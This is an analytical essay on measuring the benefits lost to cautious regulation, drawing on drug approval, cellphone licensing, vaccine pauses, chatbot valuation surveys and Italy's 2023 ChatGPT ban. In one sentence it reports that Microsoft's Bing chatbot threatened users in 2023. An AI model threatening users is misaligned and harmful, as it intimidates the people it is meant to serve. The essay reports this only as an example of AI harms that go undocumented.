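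Gregory Rosston, then the FCC's deputy chief economist, thought 50 per cent might be far too low. A handset cost $2,600 in 1983 and $250 in 1991, so an earlier service would have been a luxury for much longer. He also pointed out that the FCC's 1974 and 1975 plans would have given the airwaves to a single operator, whereas the later decision created two competitors. A faster decision might therefore have meant years of monopoly prices.

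Hausman complained that the FCC had never compared the surplus customers were losing with the harm it feared from cross-subsidy. Pakes replied that Hausman's paper did not count the benefits of delay either. The paper also left out services that companies never proposed. *Telecommunications Regulation and New Services* found that moving away from traditional profit controls in Indiana tripled the rate at which the telephone company created services and almost eliminated approval delays. The increase doesn't show what the services were worth, but it suggests that the wait for approval was only part of the loss.

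### Free services that keep changing

Hausman's method requires a product that people already buy at varying prices, so it can measure the cost of a delay only afterwards, too late to help a regulator decide whether to impose one. It is even harder to apply to chatbots, because most users pay nothing and the product may change from month to month.

Surveys can supply prices where they are missing. In *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* (2018), Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis explored valuing free digital services by asking people how much money they would need to give one up. In *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues applied this method to AI. They asked about 1,500 American users in July 2025 and 1,900 in March 2026 whether they would go without all AI tools for a month in return for a random sum between $1 and $500.

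The share of people who refused each sum gives a demand curve. The average value per user rose from $98 a month in 2025 to $124.50 in 2026, while the number of users grew from 99 million to 115 million. Multiplying the average value by the number of users and by 12 months gives a consumer surplus of $116 billion a year for 2025 and $172 billion for 2026. Nguyen's online update, *What is generative AI worth?*, puts the surplus at $183 billion in July 2026. For comparison, worldwide consumer revenue from these tools was about $14 billion in 2025.

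Most users value the tools far less than the average suggests. The median in March 2026 was about $11 a month. Collis, one of the team, gave points on an earlier demand curve, on which 44 per cent of users would have given up AI for a month for $1, but 12 per cent would have refused $400. Joining his points with straight lines gives an average of about $98, half of which comes from the part of the curve between $150 and $400. He used the same $98 to estimate a surplus of $97 billion for 2024. That may be too high, since a small survey in December 2024 found a median of only $0.52.

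The estimates also depend on the highest sum offered. In March 2026, 12 per cent of users refused $500. Counting each of them at $500 contributes $60 to the average of $124.50. If they would have required $1,000, the annual surplus would be about $255 billion instead of $172 billion. But the offers were hypothetical, and some users may have refused a sum they would have accepted in cash.

Few restrictions would take away every AI tool at once. A rule that blocked one chatbot would leave its users free to switch, and the survey found no significant difference in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. A rule that delayed upgrades would leave users with older versions. If better models caused the whole rise of $26.50 a month in value per user between the two surveys, freezing quality at the July 2025 level would have cost users about $3 billion a month by March 2026, compared with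 $14 billion for losing the tools entirely. The $3 billion may be an overestimate, because people also learn to get more out of a tool they already have. Value per user fell slightly between March and July 2026, so it isn't safe to use the earlier trend to value a future delay.

### The drugs that never reached the market

The best-known estimate of what is lost through caution concerns the US drug law of 1962. Congress passed it after the sedative thalidomide caused birth defects, mainly in Europe. Companies already had to show that a new drug was safe. The law also made them prove that it worked, and it removed the time limit on the FDA's decision. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) asked whether the money patients saved by not buying useless drugs was worth more than the good drugs they lost.

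He first estimated the shortfall in new drugs. Companies had introduced about 41.5 drugs with new chemical formulas a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. He built a model from data for the years before the law, using the size of the drug market and spending on doctors, and it predicted about 41 a year afterwards. He attributed the whole shortfall to the law.

Peltzman then estimated demand curves from the prices and market shares of new drugs. The drugs introduced in a typical year before the law produced a surplus of $51.9 million a year, compared with $9.9 million for those introduced in a typical year after it. Patients would lose the difference, $42 million, in every year they might have used the missing drugs. Peltzman treated that loss as permanent and discounted it at 10 per cent, which gave a total of $420 million for each year's missing drugs.

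The law could still have been worthwhile if many of the old drugs had been useless. Peltzman reasoned that doctors would discover this within a few years and stop prescribing them. But drugs introduced from 1960 to 1962 made up 8.3 per cent of prescriptions in their categories a year after launch and the same share three years later. He concluded that waste had been trivial, and that the law cost patients $300 million to $400 million a year in lost innovation and about $50 million in higher prices. After allowing for some savings on useless drugs, he compared the overall effect to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on prescriptions.

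This test is valid only if doctors can tell which drugs work. Seidman argued in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977) that they generally can't learn much from experience without large controlled experiments, and that they rely heavily on what manufacturers tell them. A useless drug can look effective when the patient would have recovered anyway. If doctors kept believing in such drugs, steady sales would reflect lasting ignorance, and the surplus Peltzman measured would include money wasted on them.

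Peltzman's own data are consistent with this. When he checked new drugs against the American Medical Association's evaluations, 16 of the 80 from 1960 to 1962 were of doubtful effectiveness or no better than alternatives, compared with nine of the 94 from 1964 to 1970. The difference fell just short of statistical significance. He gave it little weight because spending on the doubtful drugs was small compared with the surplus from the rest, but that comparison again relies on doctors' demand as a measure of the other drugs' value.

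The forecast is also open to question because it came from only 15 years of data, and introductions had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law. A comparison with Britain gives a smaller fall than Peltzman's model. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960 and 1961, but only 0.52 times as many from 1966 to 1971. This is a relative fall of 54 per cent, while the model implies 66 per cent for the same years. William Wardell, a professor of pharmacology, used similar comparisons to argue that Americans were waiting longer for useful medicines, a problem that became known as the drug lag. The law probably prevented many drugs from reaching patients, but the dollar value of the loss is much less certain.

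Peltzman left drug safety out of the paper but discussed it in a longer study, where he compared the harm from an occasional disaster like thalidomide with the harm from delaying major advances. Seidman called that analysis "necessarily highly speculative", because nobody knows how many disasters the law prevented.

### Faster approval, with the harm included

The Prescription Drug User Fee Acts, the first of which Congress passed in 1992, made it easier to measure both sides. Under these acts, drug companies pay fees that fund faster reviews by the FDA. In *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005) estimated that the economic gain from earlier sales was equivalent to 180,000 to 310,000 years of life.

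Philipson and colleagues compared this gain with the harm from drugs that companies had submitted under the new system and later withdrew for safety reasons, which was at most about 56,000 life-years. They explained that this is an extreme upper bound because they attributed every withdrawal to the user fees and assumed that no patient benefited from any of the drugs. Even so, the net gain would be at least 124,000 life-years.

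However, the harm comes from estimates of injury, while the gain is an amount of money converted into life-years. If a year of life is worth $100,000, a gain of $1 billion equals 10,000 life-years, but nobody has counted those years in actual patients. If doctors and patients overvalued the new drugs, the estimated gain is too high. The estimate of harm may also be too low. Critics of a later version of the analysis argue that its data understated the damage from one drug, the painkiller Vioxx, which its manufacturer withdrew after research linked it to heart attacks.

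This approach would work for studying a change in how quickly regulators review medical AI, but product withdrawals would be a poor measure of harm. A company that finds a fault in its software can often fix it with an update and keep selling the product, so researchers would need records of errors and injuries from the hospitals that use it.

### A standard of proof for each disease

Regulators can also change how much evidence they require. Drug trials conventionally use a threshold that gives a drug with no effect a 2.5 per cent chance of passing. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) looks for the threshold that minimises the expected harm from approving ineffective drugs and rejecting effective ones. It weighs the two errors using data on how much death and disability each disease causes in the United States.

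Suppose companies test 100 useless drugs and 100 effective ones. At the usual threshold, two or three useless drugs pass and, with trials of a certain size, about 30 effective ones fail. At a threshold of 25 per cent, 25 useless drugs pass but only about three effective ones fail. As in Kaivanto's formula, the better threshold depends on which error does more damage. In the table, the less serious error counts as one unit of damage and the more serious error as ten.

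| Threshold | Useless drugs approved | Effective drugs rejected | Total cost if rejecting an effective drug is worse | Total cost if approving a useless drug is worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 2.5 | 30 | 302.5 | 55 |
| 25% | 25 | 3 | 55 | 253 |

The best threshold can vary just as much between real diseases. A working-paper version of *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* put it at 27.9 per cent for pancreatic cancer, because the disease is usually fatal and patients had no good alternative. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was stricter than 2.5 per cent. A single standard for every disease is therefore too cautious for some patients and too lax for others.

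The calculation also needs a pre-trial estimate of how likely the drug is to work. Regulators are becoming more open to using such estimates. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) describes draft FDA guidance that treats them as pre-study information rather than personal opinion. But a much looser threshold could lower the estimate. If more than a quarter of useless drugs could pass, companies would have more reason to test weak candidates, and a larger share of the drugs in trials would be useless.

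The same reasoning could determine how much evidence a hospital AI tool needs before release. A tool for a deadly condition that doctors usually miss could qualify with weaker evidence than one that competes with a good existing test. This reasoning would work less well for a general chatbot, which has thousands of uses and no single disease from which to calculate the harm of an error.

### Turning deaths and illness into money

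If each of 100,000 people would pay $70 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. Miller and Tucker used this figure as the value of a statistical life. It doesn't mean that anyone would accept $7 million to be killed, and it may not apply to large risks, for which people usually want much more compensation.

The value of a statistical life counts every death equally. Analysts who want to account for age and illness use healthy life-years, in which a year of perfect health counts as 1 and a year of illness as some fraction. Preventing the death of an 80-year-old who would live another five years at 0.7 of full health gains 3.5 healthy life-years. Preventing the death of a newborn might gain 75. At $100,000 a year, the first is worth $350,000 and the second $7.5 million, whereas both would be worth $7 million using the value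 of a statistical life. A delay to heart scans for the elderly could therefore look 20 times as costly using the value of a statistical life as it would using healthy life-years.

Healthy life-years also capture benefits that a count of deaths would miss. If an AI tool raises 1,000 patients from 0.6 to 0.7 of full health for two years, they gain 200 healthy life-years even if it prevents no deaths. The fractions usually come from surveys about how bad a condition would be, and people who live with a disability may rate it as less severe than those who imagine it.

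Researchers shouldn't add these values to a consumer surplus that already includes them. A patient who would pay $5,000 for a treatment is presumably paying for better health, so adding the value of the healthy life-years to the $5,000 would count the same benefit twice.

### Discounting

The choice of discount rate can change an estimate more than any of the medical evidence. A permanent loss of $42 million a year, Peltzman's figure, is worth $420 million at 10 per cent ($42 million ÷ 0.10) but $1.4 billion at 3 per cent. The rate matters much less when the benefit would have been temporary. If better drugs would have replaced the missing ones after 15 years, the loss is worth $319 million at 10 per cent and $501 million at 3 per cent.

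The discount rate also matters less when a rule only delays a benefit. Suppose a tool would produce $100 million of benefits a year, and a rule postpones its launch by two years. The loss is $191 million at 3 per cent and $174 million at 10 per cent. These figures are close because nearly all of the loss occurs soon. If the delay would also prevent $500 million of harm in 20 years, preventing that harm is worth $277 million today at 3 per cent but only $74 million at 10 per cent. The delay is therefore worthwhile at 3 per cent but not at 10 per cent.

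Economists disagree about whether to discount health in the same way as money. Someone can invest $100 today and have more next year, but can't save a year of life for later. Discounting at 3 per cent shrinks a newborn's 75 healthy years to about 30, which many people would find hard to defend as a judgement about the child. But if money is discounted and health isn't, postponing a life-saving programme can always make it look like better value, because only the cost shrinks. An estimate of what is lost through caution should at least show the result at more than one rate.

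### Who gains and who bears the risk

Adding up gains and losses hides who receives them. Philipson and colleagues found that faster drug approval raised producers' surplus, roughly their profit, by $11 billion to $13 billion. The total counts these gains the same as patients' gains, but a regulator whose job is to protect patients may not want to treat them as equal. Hausman's method represents all customers by a single average one, as Pakes pointed out, so it can't show how a delay affected different groups.

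In the chatbot survey, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the median value was about $37 a month higher for regular users than for infrequent ones, after adjusting for other characteristics. Measures based on money can favour the rich, who can afford to pay more for the same benefit and may demand more to give it up. Income was only weakly related to value in this survey, so that bias may be small for chatbots, but it could be much larger for an expensive medical scan.

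The person who may benefit from a medicine is usually the one who takes the risk. Someone with pancreatic cancer might reasonably accept a drug that a healthier person would refuse. The harms of AI, however, can fall on people who never chose to use it. Suppose a voice-cloning tool is worth $50 to each of a million users, but criminals use it to steal $400,000 from each of 100 non-users. The users gain $50 million and the victims lose $40 million, so the tool has a net benefit of $10 million. But if losses imposed on non-users count one and a half times as much, the victims' losses count as $60 million, and restricting the tool is better on this measure.

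Patients who are ill now lose the most when a longer trial delays a treatment, while later patients gain the most from what the trial finds. Neither group can compensate the other, and no valuation method settles how much a regulator should ask current patients to give up for the sake of later ones.

### Choosing a method

| Method | What it needs | What it misses | AI restriction it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
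| Demand curve from sales (Hausman) | Sales at a range of prices, after launch | Value at prices nobody has charged, and harm to non-users | A past delay to a paid product |
| Survey of compensation (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | A large sample of current users | How people would act with real money, and the value of switching to another tool | A ban on a whole type of free service |
| Missing products (Peltzman) | Many products from before and after the rule, and a forecast without it | Safety, and quality that buyers can't judge | Compulsory approval for a large category of products |
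| Speed against safety (Philipson and colleagues) | Review times, sales and records of injuries | Harm that nobody traced to the product | Faster or slower review of medical AI |
| Threshold for evidence (Isakov and colleagues) | The chance that a product works and the cost of each error | Changes in what developers choose to test | The standard of proof for a diagnostic tool |
| Deaths averted or healthy life-years | A reliable estimate of the effect on patients | Convenience, privacy and other benefits outside health | Limits on a clinical tool that researchers have tested on patient outcomes |

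## Whether the harms of caution are harder to see

A regulator could use these methods to compare wrongful restriction with wrongful permission before making a decision. Critics of precaution argue that political pressure gets in the way. A patient who suffers an injury from a permitted product can complain in public, while the family of someone who died for want of a blocked one may never learn that it existed. This claim, the visibility asymmetry, has three premises and a conclusion:

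1. People can usually identify the victims of a permitted product, but not the victims of its absence.
2. Voters, courts and journalists blame officials mainly for the victims they can identify.
3. Officials try to avoid blame.
4. Officials therefore block some products that would do more good than harm.

Suppose a tool would save 100 patients and kill 20. If the public notices nine in ten of the deaths the tool causes but only one in ten of the deaths it would have prevented, an official can expect blame for 18 deaths after approving the tool and ten after refusing it. Refusing is therefore safer for the official, even though 80 more patients die as a result.

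### From broken windows to drug approvals

The French economist Frédéric Bastiat made the general point in his 1850 essay *What Is Seen and What Is Not Seen* (published in English by Econlib). A boy breaks a window, and onlookers console his father by saying that the repair gives the glazier six francs of work. They overlook the shoemaker, who would have received the six francs if the window hadn't been broken. Bastiat thought trade restrictions also harmed people whom observers overlook.

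Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s, complained that Congress had held countless hearings to criticise drug approvals but had never investigated a failure to approve a drug. The economist Milton Friedman publicised Peltzman's estimate of what patients lost after the 1962 drug law. He argued that an official who approved another thalidomide would be on every front page, but would hear very little about holding back a life-saving drug.

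But Bastiat's essay can support caution as well as permission. He wrote that a pleasant first effect usually hides a bad later one, "and vice versa", and gave sloth and overspending as examples of habits that are pleasant at first and harmful later. A product that delights its users this year and harms them in 20 years fits his description as well as a trade barrier does. The public can also reward caution. In 1962 President Kennedy gave a medal to Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who had refused to approve thalidomide, although nobody could name the American children she had protected. The injured children in Europe made them easy to imagine.

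Another version of the argument doesn't depend on blame. If a regulator wrongly permits a product, injuries occur, doctors report them and the regulator can reverse the decision. If it wrongly blocks one, no new evidence appears, so the mistake can last for decades. Even a regulator that cared equally about both errors would correct wrongful approvals faster. This is the critics' strongest argument, but it assumes that injuries show up quickly, that people recognise the cause and that withdrawing the product stops the damage.

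### Which victims people can identify

Thalidomide's victims were easy to identify because the drug caused limb defects that doctors rarely saw otherwise. Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks, which are common, so no one could tell which patients' heart attacks it had caused. Victims are often identifiable because their injuries are rare, but a permitted product can cause common injuries as easily as rare ones.

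The victims of a restriction are sometimes easy to identify too. People with a fatal diagnosis often know which drug they are waiting for. In October 1988, AIDS activists protested outside the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and that month the agency announced quicker procedures for drugs that treat life-threatening diseases.

| | Victims easy to identify | Victims hard to identify |
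|---|---|---|
| Product permitted | Babies with limb defects from thalidomide | Vioxx users who had heart attacks |
| Product restricted or delayed | People with AIDS waiting for experimental drugs | Newborns in hospitals that bought electronic records late |

The first premise is therefore true of only some products. It is most convincing for preventive tools and products nobody has developed yet, because the people who would use them don't know they are missing anything.

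### Experiments on identified victims

Psychologists have tested whether people care more about a particular victim than about an unknown one. Small and Loewenstein's *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (2003) came closest to a regulator's situation, because it gave no names or photographs and varied only whether the victim had already been chosen. In a laboratory game where a random draw decided who lost money, participants were more willing to compensate the losers after the draw than just before it. In a field study, people also gave more to a charity when it had already chosen the family it would help.

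Better-known experiments identify the victim with a name or a photograph, and their results have replicated poorly. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of replications, reports a failed replication of an influential 2007 experiment. Identifying the victim explained none of the variation in the results, and the upper bound of the confidence interval was 0.3 per cent.

Another team repeated a 2005 experiment by Kogut and Ritov, in which people had been most generous towards a single identified child. The team asked 1,835 Americans how much of a hypothetical $5 they would give to one sick child or to eight. Neither the number of children nor the names and photographs made a detectable difference to the amount. In 2016, Lee and Feeley had pooled 41 effects from earlier experiments and found a correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and people's willingness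 to help. The correlation fell to 0.002 when Maier and colleagues adjusted for journals' preference for positive results.

These failures weaken the second premise less than they might seem to, because the experiments measured donations and the premise is about blame. An identified victim can also sue, testify before a legislature or speak to a journalist, whether or not the public feels more sympathy for people with names. But the argument should rest on what identified victims can do, not on the photograph experiments.

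### Experiments on acts and omissions

The evidence is stronger for omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from an action more severely than the same harm from doing nothing. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked people whether they would vaccinate a hypothetical child. In the standard version of the task, described in *No evidence that omission and confirmation biases affect the perception and recall*, a disease kills 10 in 10,000 unvaccinated children. The vaccine prevents the disease but can have fatal side effects, and participants decide whether to vaccinate at each level of risk from 0 to 10 deaths in 10,000. Someone who refuses at a risk of 5 in 10,000 leaves the child with twice the chance of death.

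*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, a meta-analysis of 21 samples, found that people tend to judge harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions, with an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). An effect of that size means that the average person judging a harmful act is harsher than about two-thirds of those judging a harmful omission. The effect was larger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions. Some tests suggested publication bias, but the effect remained after most corrections for it.

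Critics had objected that vaccination is an unusually complicated moral choice, and that many experiments showed each participant both the act and the omission, inviting them to compare the two. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) avoided both problems in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* by giving 313 people simpler stories and showing each person only one version. In one story, a tennis player knows that the salad dressing will make his opponent ill, and either recommends it or keeps quiet while the opponent orders it. Participants judged the recommendation more immoral by about 0.46 standard deviations, but they expected slightly more regret from characters who had done nothing.

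The bias also seems to affect real choices. *Nudging Immunity* describes a study by DiBonaventura and Chapman in which people who showed more omission bias in a hypothetical scenario were less likely to get a free flu vaccine. But these people were choosing for themselves, whereas a regulator's job includes preventing harm. The meta-analysis found some indication that a person's role changes the size of the effect, but it included too few studies to be sure.

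Even if officials share omission bias, it doesn't always favour restriction. A new drug stays off the market unless the FDA approves it, so the bias favours caution. Once a product is in use, restricting it requires action, so the bias favours leaving it alone. Most chatbots reach the public without regulatory approval, so omission bias should make officials slower to restrict them. It would favour caution mainly for AI tools that need clearance, such as many medical devices.

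### The Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause

On 13 April 2021 the FDA and CDC recommended that Americans stop using Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine while they investigated six cases of a rare and dangerous type of blood clot. All six patients were women aged 18 to 48, and one had died. About 6.8 million people had received the vaccine. Ten days later, the agencies had confirmed 15 cases, and they lifted the pause and added a warning.

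At first sight, this is what the argument predicts. The agencies had records of six women, while nobody could name the people who would catch COVID-19 because of the delay. The disease was killing roughly 700 Americans a day, or about 20 per million people over ten days. The clots eventually killed about one person for every two million vaccinated. If a million people at average risk had simply waited ten days, up to 20 of them might have died because of the pause, many more than the clots would have killed.

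However, most people didn't have to wait, because the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines were widely available and Johnson & Johnson's had accounted for less than 5 per cent of American doses. If four in five of the million had received another vaccine just as soon, the loss would have been about four lives. The pause also gave the agencies time to warn doctors that heparin, a standard treatment for clots, could make these patients worse. But it may have caused some people to lose confidence in vaccination altogether, and any resulting deaths would count as harms of the pause.

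The agencies' later decisions fit the argument less well. Before lifting the pause, CDC's advisers compared the expected clots with the hospital admissions and deaths that the vaccine would prevent, so they did count the people who would be harmed without it, even though no one could name them. In May 2022, when other vaccines were plentiful, the FDA restricted this one mainly to adults who could not or would not take an alternative. A regulator weighing risks and benefits could have decided to pause the vaccine, resume it and later restrict it.

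We therefore can't tell from the pause whether fear of blame drove the agencies. A better test would compare products with the same expected harm, some causing rare injuries that doctors can trace to the product and others raising the rate of a common disease. If regulators restrict the first group much more readily, visibility is affecting their decisions. In their study of trial thresholds, Isakov and colleagues found the usual standard too strict for pancreatic cancer but slightly too lenient for prostate cancer, which also counts against a uniform bias.

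### Companies can see their own losses

A company whose product is waiting for approval knows what each month of delay costs it and can hire lobbyists to tell officials, but the product's future victims can't organise because they don't yet know who they are. The second premise omits this pressure.

Newton (2026), who runs a company that assembles patients' medical histories, argues against delay in *Why a slowdown on AI could cost patients their lives*. Newton cites an estimate that diagnostic error kills or permanently disables 795,000 Americans a year. The article also describes a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, in which AI-supported reading of mammograms found 29 per cent more cancers without more false alarms and reduced the work of reading scans by 44 per cent.

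The trial is good evidence of what one tool can do. But 795,000 is the total number of cases of harm from diagnostic error, which Newton calls the baseline that a slowdown would protect. The harm from a slowdown includes only the cases that new AI would have prevented during the delay. If better tools would have prevented 2 per cent of the total, a one-year delay would mean about 16,000 more cases than without it, and fewer if hospitals could keep using the tools they already have. Newton also points out that the FDA has authorised more than 1,500 AI devices, and asks supporters of a slowdown to exempt medicine. That exemption would remove much of the loss.

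Newton reverses the usual view that the harms of caution are harder to see, arguing that we can count them today while the harms of AI are speculation. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a trial can measure the benefits of an existing tool, but nobody can run a trial of a disaster that has not happened.

Lobbying doesn't reveal all the harms of caution, though. A company lobbies for products it expects to sell, so a cheap tool that would earn little profit may have no advocate. The apps that developers never launched after the GDPR have no advocate either. An established company may even welcome a rule that keeps out competitors.

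### Harms of permission that stay hidden

*Matthew Barnett's Shortform* says it is hard to name a single technology that society clearly regulates too little. Cigarettes are an obvious candidate. They still kill nearly half a million Americans a year, mostly through diseases that non-smokers also get, and usually after decades of use.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes how companies can keep such harms hidden. In debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, industries promoted biased research and insisted that the evidence was too uncertain to justify action. In 1965, a cancer doctor told Congress that it should not act on smoking without reasonably positive evidence. The paper compares his testimony with recent objections to AI regulation that use very similar wording.

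Similar wording doesn't show that the AI critics are wrong. People who ask for more evidence are sometimes right, and a list of famous cover-ups leaves out the cases in which a feared harm turned out not to exist. Tobacco does show, however, that a harm can kill many people and still be hard to see for decades, especially when the companies best placed to find the victims profit from not looking.

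Some of these conditions apply to AI. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because the documents could be used against them in court. Casper and colleagues also cite a review of 100 influential machine-learning papers, which found that the papers overwhelmingly emphasised performance over users' rights and ethical principles. If researchers mostly measure what AI does well, its benefits will be better documented than its harms.

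A catastrophe that has not happened has no visible victims either. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues cite that record as one reason engineers neglected warnings. A long run of safe use is good evidence about frequent accidents but weak evidence about rare ones. If a disaster has a 2 per cent chance of occurring each year, the chance of ten years without one is 82 per cent.

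Whether the harms of caution are harder to see than the harms of permission therefore depends on the product and the institution. A regulator who must approve each drug will hear about a rare injury if doctors can trace it to the drug. No official approved cigarettes, so there was nobody in particular to blame when smokers died. Someone who claims that an AI rule is too strict because its victims are invisible has to show that the victims of permitting the product would be easier to see.

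### Harming people and failing to help them

Even if both groups of victims were equally visible, some people would say they have different moral claims. This disagreement came up in an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), which considers when people alive today would benefit from launching AI far more capable than humans. One participant argued that a pause would gravely harm billions of people by delaying medical progress. The participant wrote that someone who prevents a cure for cancer from being developed has harmed the patient who then dies of it, whatever the loss is called.

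Another participant replied that patients can sue a factory whose pollution gave them cancer, but not a scientist who retired a year before he would have found the cure, or an agency that refused a grant. On this view, the disease killed the patient, and the people who slowed the research only failed to help. The first participant answered that force makes the difference. Holding a gun to a surgeon's head to stop an operation harms the patient, and a government that forbids research does something similar. The other participant replied that a surgeon who walks out halfway through an operation also harms the patient, without using force.

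Part of the dispute was about words. The second participant eventually accepted that a person who dies has suffered a harm, but still denied that the regulator is responsible, and suggested calling the deaths a "cost" of regulation. Both sides can use that word to count the deaths without first agreeing on who is to blame.

Two hypothetical patients, Ruth and Daniel, go to different hospitals with chest pain. An AI tool at Ruth's hospital wrongly classifies her as low risk, a doctor sends her home and she dies. The same tool would have caught Daniel's condition, but a regulator has barred his hospital from using it, and he dies too. If each would otherwise have lived 20 more healthy years, an estimate of total harm should count 20 years for each.

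The distinction between harming and failing to help doesn't automatically favour caution when a regulator is deciding. Ruth died because of something the hospital did to her, and she may never have agreed to rely on the software, but the regulator only failed to stop the hospital from using a faulty tool. In Daniel's case, the regulator prevented a hospital from helping him, which is closer to the gun at the surgeon's head. If the tool had not existed yet and the government had merely declined to fund it, his case would be closer to the refused grant.

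People who still think that injuries matter more can give them extra weight after counting the harms. The tool in the earlier example saves 100 patients and kills 20, so permitting it is better if each death it causes counts for less than five deaths it prevents. If the regulator states the weight it used, others can challenge it, which they can't do if the regulator leaves Daniel out of the count.

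### Counting both kinds of victim

Regulators could keep a public register of products they have delayed or refused. Each entry would record the dates, the reason, how many people were expected to use the product and what they would use instead. If NICE had recorded in March 2023 how many CaRi-Heart analyses the NHS would otherwise have bought, the estimate of deaths from the delay would depend on one fewer guess. Companies would have an incentive to exaggerate the expected use, so someone independent should make the forecast.

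Hospitals can sometimes identify people like Daniel. Once a barred tool becomes available, researchers can run it on scans taken while it was barred. Suppose it flags 40 patients who later died, and trials suggest that treatment would have prevented one in four of those deaths. The restriction then led to about ten deaths, which should be weighed against any harm that false alarms would have done to other patients.

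For harms of permission, *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement* (Esmer and Ozel, 2026) proposes a standardised, independently verified system for tracking the harms of AI. Casper and colleagues also recommend incident reporting, as one of 15 measures for gathering evidence, and found that only two of the seven jurisdictions they compared in February 2025 required it. They argue that uncertainty about AI's risks can be a reason to postpone limits on what developers may do, but is a reason to introduce reporting rules sooner.

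Reports of harm are hard to interpret without knowing how many people were exposed or how often a product was used. Six blood clots were informative because the CDC knew how many people had been vaccinated. If reports about a chatbot rise from 100 to 150 a year while its use doubles, the rate of reported harm falls by a quarter, but news stories would probably report a 50% increase in incidents. Developers would therefore need to disclose usage along with incidents.

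If a country built only an incident database, the harms of permitting AI would become easier to see, but the harms of caution would not. A register of delays alone would have the opposite effect. The register would also need to track products after they are refused, because some will fail in later trials or injure people in countries that allowed them. Without that tracking, nobody would record the harm those refusals prevented.

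## Restrictions on AI products: what has been estimated

Without registers of this kind, researchers have had to estimate the benefits lost to AI restrictions from whatever evidence was available. The best natural experiment is Italy's month without ChatGPT, and the best safety records come from driverless cars. For therapy chatbots and general AI laws, most published figures measure something other than these lost benefits, such as symptoms in a short trial or hours of paperwork.

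### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for users in Italy. It restored the service on 28 April, after adding age checks and letting people object to the use of their data for training. The block came without warning and applied only in Italy, so economists could compare Italians with people in similar countries. Their results apply to the chatbots of early 2023, which were far weaker than today's.

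Three papers measure programmers' output on GitHub, a website where developers share code and which keeps a public, timed record of their changes. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) tracks about 8,200 developers in Italy, Austria and France. On the first two working days of Italy's ban, Italians who listed an employer or other organisation became about half as likely to publish a release (a finished version of a program). The effect then disappeared.

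Only about 2.4 per cent of these developers published a release on a typical day, and the Italian sample included about 960 of them, so the 50 per cent fall amounts to roughly 23 missing releases over two days. Some of those may have come out later in the week. The developers' total activity did not fall, and neither did releases by Italian developers without an organisation.

Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper a year later with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which used more than 36,000 developers, added Spain to the comparison and looked at four working days on either side of the ban. Overall output did not change significantly, although Italians resolved fewer bug reports and other open issues. Italian developers with newer accounts became about 10 per cent more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the ban, and project owners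 accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing beginners down, in which case the ban briefly helped them. They cite a test in which 52 per cent of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were wrong and readers missed the errors 39 per cent of the time.

In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about beginners. They followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, including the four weeks of the ban and the four weeks after it. Output, measured by new projects, code changes and proposals to merge code, fell by 6.4 per cent during the ban. It fell by 15.2 per cent among the quarter of developers with the newest accounts and did not change significantly among the others.

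Differences in method explain some of the conflict. The 2024 paper classes the newer half of accounts as less experienced, while Bonabi and colleagues use the newest quarter. The 2024 paper also mainly measures whether a developer did anything on a given day, so it could miss people who kept working but got less done. This measure can't be the whole explanation, because Kreitmeir and Raschky found a similar pattern when they counted actions. The longer study is a better guide to a month-long ban, since the first few days may mostly reflect surprise.

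Even so, the 6.4 per cent figure is uncertain. Output was about 8 per cent lower in the first week of the ban, almost normal in the third and about 7 per cent lower in the fourth. The fourth week included Liberation Day, a public holiday that fell on a Tuesday. Bonabi and colleagues adjusted for the number of working days, but this would not account for people who also took the Monday off. The loss was also small in absolute terms. Italian developers averaged 5.9 recorded actions a week, so a 6.4 per cent fall means about one fewer action every two and a half weeks. That average includes developers who never used ChatGPT, so those who relied on it presumably lost more.

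Bonabi and colleagues also count a 9.6 per cent rise in knowledge sharing, such as reviewing other people's code, as a benefit of getting ChatGPT back. This is hard to accept, because they compared the weeks after the ban with the weeks before it, and Italians had ChatGPT in both periods. Developers may have been catching up on reviews they had put off, in which case the ban only delayed some of the work that seemed lost.

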